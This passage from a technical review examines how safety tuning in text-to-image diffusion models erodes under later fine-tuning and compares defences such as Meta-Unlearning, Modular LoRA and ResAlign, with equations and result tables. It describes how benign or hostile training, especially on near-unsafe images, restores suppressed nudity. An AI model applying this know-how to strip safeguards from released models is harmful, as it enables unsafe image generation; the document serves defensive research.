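| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.300 | 0.850 | 0.620 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.315 | 0.910 | 0.630 |

UCE scores higher than ESD on every model, and both score lower with translated captions. Newer model designs show no clear improvement. This is the best sign in these studies that the problem isn't limited to models from 2022, though it covers only two methods and depends on the same doubtful scores.

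### What this means for models tuned with rewards or preferences

None of the three studies tested a model tuned with DPO or policy gradients. They tested methods that erase or unlearn concepts, but not AlignGuard, DUO, SafeDiffusion-R1 or *FlowErase-RL*. Their results apply to a related family of methods and do not show how these four would fare after further fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues advise merging AlignGuard's safety LoRA into the model's weights, which they say makes the alignment difficult to reverse. The appendix says more narrowly that it is hard to reverse without retraining. Benign fine-tuning is a form of retraining, and the paper reports no experiments that train the merged model further.

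A little arithmetic shows why merging offers no guarantee. Let $W$ be an original weight matrix and $\Delta W$ the change from safety tuning. The developer releases the sum, and a user then adds a new LoRA:

$$W_{\text{final}}=W+\Delta W+BA$$

Merging makes $W$ and $\Delta W$ hard to tell apart, but later fine-tuning can still change their sum. AlignGuard's LoRAs have rank 4, and the LoRAs in SPQR's Lite profile have rank 8, so in any layer that both cover, the user's LoRA has enough rank to cancel the safety change completely. Training on harmless images isn't meant to do this, and only experiments can show whether it moves the weights in that direction.

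Existing studies weakly suggest that models trained with DPO or policy gradients are vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Both approaches use gradient descent, and the largest reversals happened to methods that retrain weights that way, such as ESD and EraseDiff. By contrast, UCE, which computes its edit from a formula, kept celebrities, golf balls and dogs suppressed, and RECE, which builds on UCE, leads SPQR's ranking. But DPO and policy gradients use different losses from ESD and EraseDiff, and AlignGuard trains on thousands of varied image pairs, whereas ESD works from the name of a concept. These differences could make the suppression more or less durable.

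Applying SPQR's profiles to preference-tuned and reward-tuned models would be straightforward, since their weights behave like those of any other Stable Diffusion model. A convincing test would start with four copies of one base model, three tuned with AlignGuard, SafeDiffusion-R1 and ESD respectively, and one left untuned. Each copy would then go through the same harmless fine-tuning several times with different training seeds. The results should include the percentage of unsafe images in each category before and after this fine-tuning, as scored by a judge not used in the safety training.

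The untuned version is essential for comparison because harmless fine-tuning can change the rate of unsafe images by itself. Training on thousands of everyday photographs might make any model's pictures tamer, which could be one reason for SPQR's scores above 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning raised an AlignGuard model's unsafe rate on I2P from 11 to 20 percent and lowered the untuned model's rate from 36 to 25 percent. The gap between the two models would shrink from 25 points to 5, so most of the benefit of safety tuning would be gone even though the AlignGuard model's own rate rose by only 9 points.

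## Why suppressed content returns, and training meant to prevent it

A model that draws nudity again after training on harmless images must never have lost the ability, because those images contain no nudity to learn from. Researchers have offered several mutually compatible explanations of why ordinary training brings the nudity back, and most proposed remedies build on one of them.

### The ability stays in the weights

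Safety tuning may change the image a prompt produces without removing the model's knowledge of how to draw the unsafe one. Later training would then only have to restore the link between the prompt and that knowledge. The speed at which unsafe content returns supports this. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) took models treated with the erasure methods ESD and SDD and fine-tuned them on pictures of Pokémon characters. The share of unsafe images rose early in training, even with five training pictures, which could not have taught the models human anatomy.

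The team saw something similar in FLUX.1-dev, whose developer has not published how it aligned the model. On prompts that asked for an artist's signature, 3 percent of its images had one. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25 percent did. In November 2025, Shin, Na and colleagues found that unlearned models keep usable traces of harmful concepts (*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

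In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erasure with ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers connecting the prompt to the image, lasted longer than erasure with ESD-u, which changes the other layers. Over a series of harmless training rounds, Van Gogh's style never returned with ESD-x but returned at the sixth checkpoint with ESD-u. Golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint with ESD-x and at the first with ESD-u. These results suggest that the connection isn't always easy to restore. The paper attributes ESD-x's durability to the difficulty of restoring it, but later explains a failure on golf balls by how easy it is to restore. The ability to generate the erased content evidently remains in the weights, but that alone doesn't determine how fast the content comes back.

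### Ordinary training pulls the weights back

Later training may also first undo what the model learned most recently. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ESD models on the Pokémon pictures, unsafe images increased sharply at the start, while the models' pictures came to resemble the training set only gradually.

A short calculation shows why this could happen. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\Delta$ the change made by safety tuning. Since $\theta_0$ is already close to a minimum of the ordinary denoising loss, the loss near that point is roughly

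$$L(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx L(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient at the safety-tuned weights is $H\Delta$, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta H\Delta$. The dot product of this step with the safety change is $-\eta\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, which is negative whenever the safety change has made the model worse at harmless images. Ordinary training then shrinks the safety change, even though no training image shows anything unsafe. The calculation is approximate, because training also moves the weights towards the style of the new images. It suggests that safety tuning that does less damage to the model's harmless images should last longer.

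An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this account. They trained a LoRA on five pictures of sneakers, starting from a safety-tuned model, and attached it to the original model, which had no safety tuning. The combination produced harmful images 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a LoRA trained on the same pictures starting from the original model. The first LoRA had apparently learned to undo the safety tuning along with learning the sneakers.

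Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suggest that safety tuning leaves a model in a narrow valley, where a small step in almost any direction makes it less safe. Let $L_h$ be a loss that is low when the model is safe. If later training moves every weight by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of safety is approximately

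$$\mathbb E\big[L_h(\theta+\xi)\big]-L_h(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2L_h(\theta)\big)$$

The trace adds up the curvature along every weight, so a flatter valley means a smaller loss. The team presents this as a qualitative insight. Its weak point is that it assumes the weights move randomly. The sneaker experiment suggests that fine-tuning moves them in a particular direction, against the safety change, in which case the slope of $L_h$ matters as well as its curvature.

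### Harmless and harmful pictures share features

A model trained to draw people learns what skin looks like, which is most of what it needs to draw nudity. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, argue that retaining such related concepts makes it easier for a model to relearn the removed one. A developer can't simply remove them all. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, point out that a model can combine harmless concepts, such as a child and a glass of beer, into a harmful scene.

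If shared features matter, fine-tuning on images that resemble the suppressed content should restore more of it. Kim and colleagues tested this with three sets of illustrations: Pokémon, the anime series Naruto, and pictures from the website Danbooru that were close to unsafe but showed no exposed bodies. They also fine-tuned the original model on each set, a control that many studies lack. The table gives the percentage of generated images with exposed body parts when all weights were trained.

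| Model | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| SDD | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |

ESD's advantage over the original model shrank from 45 points to 29 after training on Pokémon and to 12.5 after training on Danbooru, so the training data's similarity to the suppressed content makes a large difference.

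Shared features can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an SDD model for 300 steps on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees, none of which have human skin, and its nudity rate rose from 1.4 to 18.3 percent. The pull back towards the original weights explains this result better.

### Little evidence from models tuned with rewards or preferences

Of these explanations, only the claim about remaining traces has been tested on a preference-tuned model. Shin and colleagues examined DUO, which Park and colleagues built on Diffusion-DPO, but did not fine-tune it further. The other experiments used erasure methods or FLUX.1-dev, and none used a denoiser trained for safety with policy gradients.

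The calculation above doesn't depend on which loss produced $\Delta$, so it should apply to AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 too. Both also use a LoRA for safety training, which may be a disadvantage. When Kim and colleagues applied ESD to all the weights and then fine-tuned all of them on Pokémon, the share of images classified as unsafe rose from 9.2 to 13.6 percent. When they used LoRA for both stages, it rose from 3.9 to 20.0 percent.

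### What each remedy assumes about the later user

*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented one of the earliest remedies. It was designed for users who deliberately train on harmful images, while others were designed for users who restore unsafe content by accident. The table compares the test conditions for each remedy. ResAlign is by Li and colleagues, and Modular LoRA is by Kim and colleagues.

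| Remedy | Later user | Amount of later training | Weights the user trains | Must the user keep a safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Hostile | 20 steps, at most 200 | Probably all | No |
| Meta-Unlearning | Mainly hostile | 50 to 300 steps | Probably all | No |
| Modular LoRA | Harmless | Three sets of illustrations | LoRA | Yes |
| ResAlign | Mainly harmless | 200 steps, at most 500 | All, LoRA and other methods | No |
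| Projected gradient unlearning | Harmless | Up to 500 images | Probably all | No |

### Moving harmful images away from clean ones

Pan and colleagues exploit catastrophic forgetting. If the model represents harmful images far from clean ones, learning to draw harmful images becomes a new task, and training for that task should damage the model rather than restore an old skill.

Unlike the contrastive losses used for alignment, theirs compares positions in latent space, the compressed grid on which the denoiser works. Let $f$ be the picture that the model predicts for a harmful prompt, and let $m_h$ and $m_c$ be the centres of the harmful and clean pictures in that space. The loss, summed over harmful prompts, is

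$$L_c=\|f-m_h\|^2-\lambda_c\max\big(0,\ \|f-m_c\|^2-l\big)$$

The first term keeps harmful images together, and the second pushes them away from the clean centre. The team set $\lambda_c=1$ and $l=0$, so when the centres are fixed, the squares of $f$ cancel, leaving a constant push from the clean centre towards the harmful one. Because the push never stops by itself, the method also relies on a very small weight for this loss and on repeated training with clean images. The model also learns false targets for harmful prompts. One version transforms the target image ("latent transformation"), and the other adds noise with a nonzero mean ("noise guidance").

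After 20 steps of harmful training, an ESD model's rate of inappropriate images on sexual prompts rose from 25 to 34 percent. With latent transformation added, the rate fell from 26 to 19 percent, and with noise guidance it fell from 22 to 20 percent. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points and the small declines could be chance. Harmful training caused modest forgetting in the ESD model with noise guidance, whose FID on harmless captions worsened by 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 for ESD alone.

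These models still generated many inappropriate images before anyone attacked them. A stronger version, trained for 2,000 steps instead of 200, started at 0.7 percent inappropriate images and stayed at or below 4 percent through 200 steps of harmful training. But this protection greatly reduced image quality, raising FID from the original model's 14.44 to 30.15.

### Making relearning destructive

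Meta-Unlearning adds a second objective to an existing erasure method. During safety training, the program simulates a step of harmful training, which turns the weights $\theta$ into

$$\theta'=\theta-\tau\nabla L(\theta;D_h)$$

where $D_h$ is a set of harmful images, $L$ the denoising loss and $\tau$ the step size. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the simulated attacker ends up with a poor model. The objective to minimise is

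$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L(\theta';D_h)-\zeta\,\big[L(\theta';D_r)-L(\theta;D_r)\big]$$

where $D_r$ contains related harmless images. The objective falls when the simulated attacker's model is bad at harmful images and has become worse at harmless ones. For small steps it is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx-L(\theta;D_h)+\tau\,\|g_h\|^2+\tau\zeta\,g_h^{\top}g_r$$

with $g_h$ and $g_r$ for the gradients on the two sets. Reducing $\|g_h\|^2$ makes each step of harmful training less effective. Making $g_h^{\top}g_r$ negative sets the two tasks against each other, because a harmful step changes the loss on harmless images by about $-\tau g_h^{\top}g_r$, which is then an increase.

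Gao and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without this objective. The table shows the percentage of images with nudity for four of these methods, before and after 300 steps of later training. The original model's rate was 97.2 percent.

| Method | Before | After harmful training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 | 34.5 | 14.8 |
| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 0.0 | 26.1 | 4.2 |
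| SDD | 1.4 | 54.2 | 18.3 |
| SDD with Meta-Unlearning | 0.0 | 48.6 | 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.8 |
| UCE with Meta-Unlearning | 1.4 | 25.4 | 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 22.5 | 7.8 |
| RECE with Meta-Unlearning | 4.2 | 13.4 | 5.6 |

The method protects better against accidental loss of safety than against the deliberate attack it was designed for. After harmless training, no protected model had a nudity rate above 8 percent. After harmful training, the protected SDD model produced nudity almost as often as the unprotected one. Every score is a multiple of 1/142, which suggests 142 test images, so a difference of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance.

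The promised self-destruction also seems temporary. In one illustration, a protected UCE model could not draw a recognisable woman after one step of harmful training, but by the twelfth step it was drawing women again, though poorly.

Self-destruction would be a serious defect if it affected legitimate users, and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* objects that the method can't distinguish them from malicious ones. Gao and colleagues found no such damage after training on harmless pictures, but those pictures contained no people. Training on a photographer's portraits would be a harder test, because portraits are close to the abilities that the method makes the model lose when it relearns nudity.

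### Training the task without the safety adapter

Kim and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the sneaker experiment. If a new LoRA learns the opposite of the safety tuning because the safety tuning is present during training, the user should detach it first. Modular LoRA trains the task LoRA, $\Delta W^*_{\text{task}}$, on the original weights $W_0$ and adds the safety LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, back only when the model generates images:

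$$W^*=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W^*_{\text{task}}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning also gives a sum of this form, but here the task LoRA had no safety change to cancel. The table shows the average percentage of images with exposed body parts after training on the three sets of illustrations.

| Safety method | Before | Ordinary LoRA training | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
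| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

Modular LoRA keeps nearly all the protection against nudity. It also helps with a wider range of harms, though ESD was much weaker against these even before fine-tuning. Q16 flagged 41.4 percent of the ESD model's images at that stage, 66.6 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 48.7 percent with Modular LoRA. In a test with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one particular subject, Modular LoRA's images matched the subject about as well as those produced after full fine-tuning.

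This method depends on the user's cooperation, because the user fine-tunes the original model, which has no safety tuning, and must then choose to attach the safety LoRA. AlignGuard instead recommends merging the safety LoRA into the model before release. A developer who releases weights publicly therefore has to choose between merging the LoRA, which makes it harder to remove, and keeping it separate, which lets it survive harmless fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can avoid this choice by attaching the safety LoRA itself. Kim and colleagues call their method an intermediate solution.

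### Simulating the later user during safety training

ResAlign needs no cooperation. Its objective penalises the harm that returns after simulated fine-tuning:

$$L_h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\big[L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_h(\theta)\big]$$

Here $R$ keeps the model close to the original on harmless prompts, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after the simulated training. The loss $L_h$ is the negative of the denoising loss on harmful images, so reducing it makes the model worse at drawing them.

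The difficulty is to calculate how a change in the starting weights $\theta$ would affect $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Tracing this through every training step takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a single problem, in which the user lowers the fine-tuning loss $L_{\text{FT}}$ but stays close to the starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\ L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

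The minimum value of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is known as the Moreau envelope. At the solution the derivative is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the gradient the program needs:

$$\nabla_\theta L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}\,\nabla L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

where $\nabla L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})$ on the right is the ordinary gradient at the fine-tuned weights and $H$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss there. In one dimension, with $\gamma=1$ and a curvature of 0.5, the factor is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. A higher curvature makes the factor smaller, because the user's training then determines the result more and the starting point less. The program doesn't invert the matrix. It starts with $x=0$ and repeats $x\leftarrow\nabla L_h-\gamma Hx$ five times, which in this example gives 0.69.

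A developer can't know how a user will train the model, so the program varies the simulated user's data, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps (5 to 30), and whether that user trains all the weights or a LoRA. The procedure takes about an hour on one graphics card.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned several safety-treated versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on harmless subsets of DreamBench++, which covers subjects and artistic styles, and DiffusionDB. The table gives the percentage of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that NudeNet flagged, and each model's FID before fine-tuning. It also includes independent tests of two earlier remedies.

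| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0 | – | – | 16.90 |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 | 18.31 |
| Pan and colleagues, noise guidance | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 | 47.21 |
| Pan and colleagues, latent transformation | 18.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 31.69 |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 11.3 | 15.2 | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 18.18 |

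ResAlign has by far the lowest rates, with slightly worse FID. Pan and colleagues' method did no better than ESD and badly damaged image quality, though they had designed it for short harmful training rather than this situation. ResAlign's rate stayed at or below 0.5 percent after four other kinds of personalised training, two of which were not in the simulation. With SDXL, the rate rose from 3.3 percent to 4.4 percent after LoRA training on one collection and to 5.9 percent after training on the other.

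Varying the simulated user's data and training settings contributed more to this success than the gradient calculation did. Without any simulation, 22.7 percent of images were unsafe after training on DreamBench++. Adding the gradient calculation with a fixed simulated user lowered the rate to 18.3 percent. Varying the user's data lowered it to 3.2 percent, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9 percent. Meta-Unlearning used a fixed simulation, which may explain much of why it did worse.

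ResAlign keeps unsafe rates low, but the model can also answer harmful or related prompts with distorted, mosaic-like pictures, because $L_h$ only rewards poor performance on harmful images. When Li and colleagues replaced this loss with ESD's, the unsafe rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning and 8.2 or 11.8 percent afterwards. A Diffusion-DPO loss might fit into the same framework because it is also differentiable, and its safe images would give the model a definite target, but Li and colleagues report no such experiment. A policy-gradient reward would be harder to use because every simulated user would require a new batch of generated images.

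### Hardening a model with projected gradients

Projected gradient unlearning, from April 2026, takes about six minutes and works on a model that has already lost a concept. The developer chooses harmless "retain" concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls. The program records the inputs $r$ that each layer receives while the model denoises images of these concepts. It finds the main directions of those inputs, places them in the columns of a matrix $M$, and removes them from every update:

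$$\nabla_W L\ \leftarrow\ \nabla_W L-\nabla_W L\,P,\qquad P=MM^{\top}$$

With plain gradient steps, a layer's output then stays the same for any input within those directions. The program runs 100 such steps, which continue the original erasure for ESD models.

The paper claims this guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the algorithm doesn't support that. The projection applies only to the developer's 100 steps, and later users fine-tune without it, so any protection must come from the weights those steps produce. The published comparison of settings lacks a useful control, which would be 100 further steps of ESD without the projection.

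Hardening had mixed results. For Van Gogh's style erased with ESD-u, it lowered the highest rate of recognisable images during later training from 71.4 to 28.6 percent. The paper reports this as complete protection because it counts a concept as revived only at 30 percent or more. For golf balls, hardening delayed the return from the first checkpoint to the fourth and lowered the peak from 75 to 40 percent. Using retain concepts that merely belonged to the same category, such as tennis balls, delayed the return only to the second checkpoint, which is further evidence that visual features matter. Hardening had no effect on the return of golf balls erased with ESD-x.

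Meta-Unlearning did better on golf balls, with a peak of 22.5 percent, and worse on Van Gogh, with 35.2 percent. The paper's explanation is that the network spreads a style over many layers but concentrates an object in a few. That remains a guess, because the paper tested only one style and one object. All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none involved unsafe content.

*Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence, acts on the decoder that turns the compressed grid into pixels. It trains the decoder to produce a corrupted picture when the grid represents something unsafe. Li, Pang and colleagues claim resistance only to the fine-tuning attacks they tested.

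### Why more training can defeat a tested defence

A test that stops after 200 steps of later training measures how fast safety disappears, so a defence can pass it by slowing the decline. If each step removes 1 percent of the remaining safety change, about 13 percent is left after 200 steps. A defence that makes the process ten times slower leaves 82 percent after 200 steps and looks very successful, but after 2,000 steps it also leaves only about 13 percent.

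Meta-Unlearning's results show this kind of delay. After 100 steps of training on one harmful dataset, an unprotected ESD-u model generated nudity in 25 percent of images, rising to 45 percent after 200 steps. The protected model reached 30 percent after 200 steps and 38 percent after 300. Protection roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given rate, and the rate was still rising when the test ended.

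Once the developer has fixed and released the weights, a hostile user can go beyond the researchers' tests by choosing other data and settings, starting again after a failure and keeping the best result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an adversary can treat the suppressed content as a new subject to learn. Other users value these models for the same ability to learn new subjects from a few images. A defence can still make an attack harder, which may deter someone with little time or skill.

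Even harmless users often train for longer than these tests cover. ResAlign's longest run was 500 steps, or 500 image presentations at its default of one image per step. Suriyakumar and colleagues usually trained for twice as many steps when they measured concept resurgence, and SPQR's Standard profile uses 50,000 to 100,000 presentations. Testing ResAlign under that profile would show whether its protection lasts through ordinary use.

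A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit the number of fine-tuning steps, screen the training images, reattach a safety LoRA and test the finished model before a customer uses it. Even a defence that holds for only 500 steps is valuable to such a company, because it can stop customers from training for longer than that.
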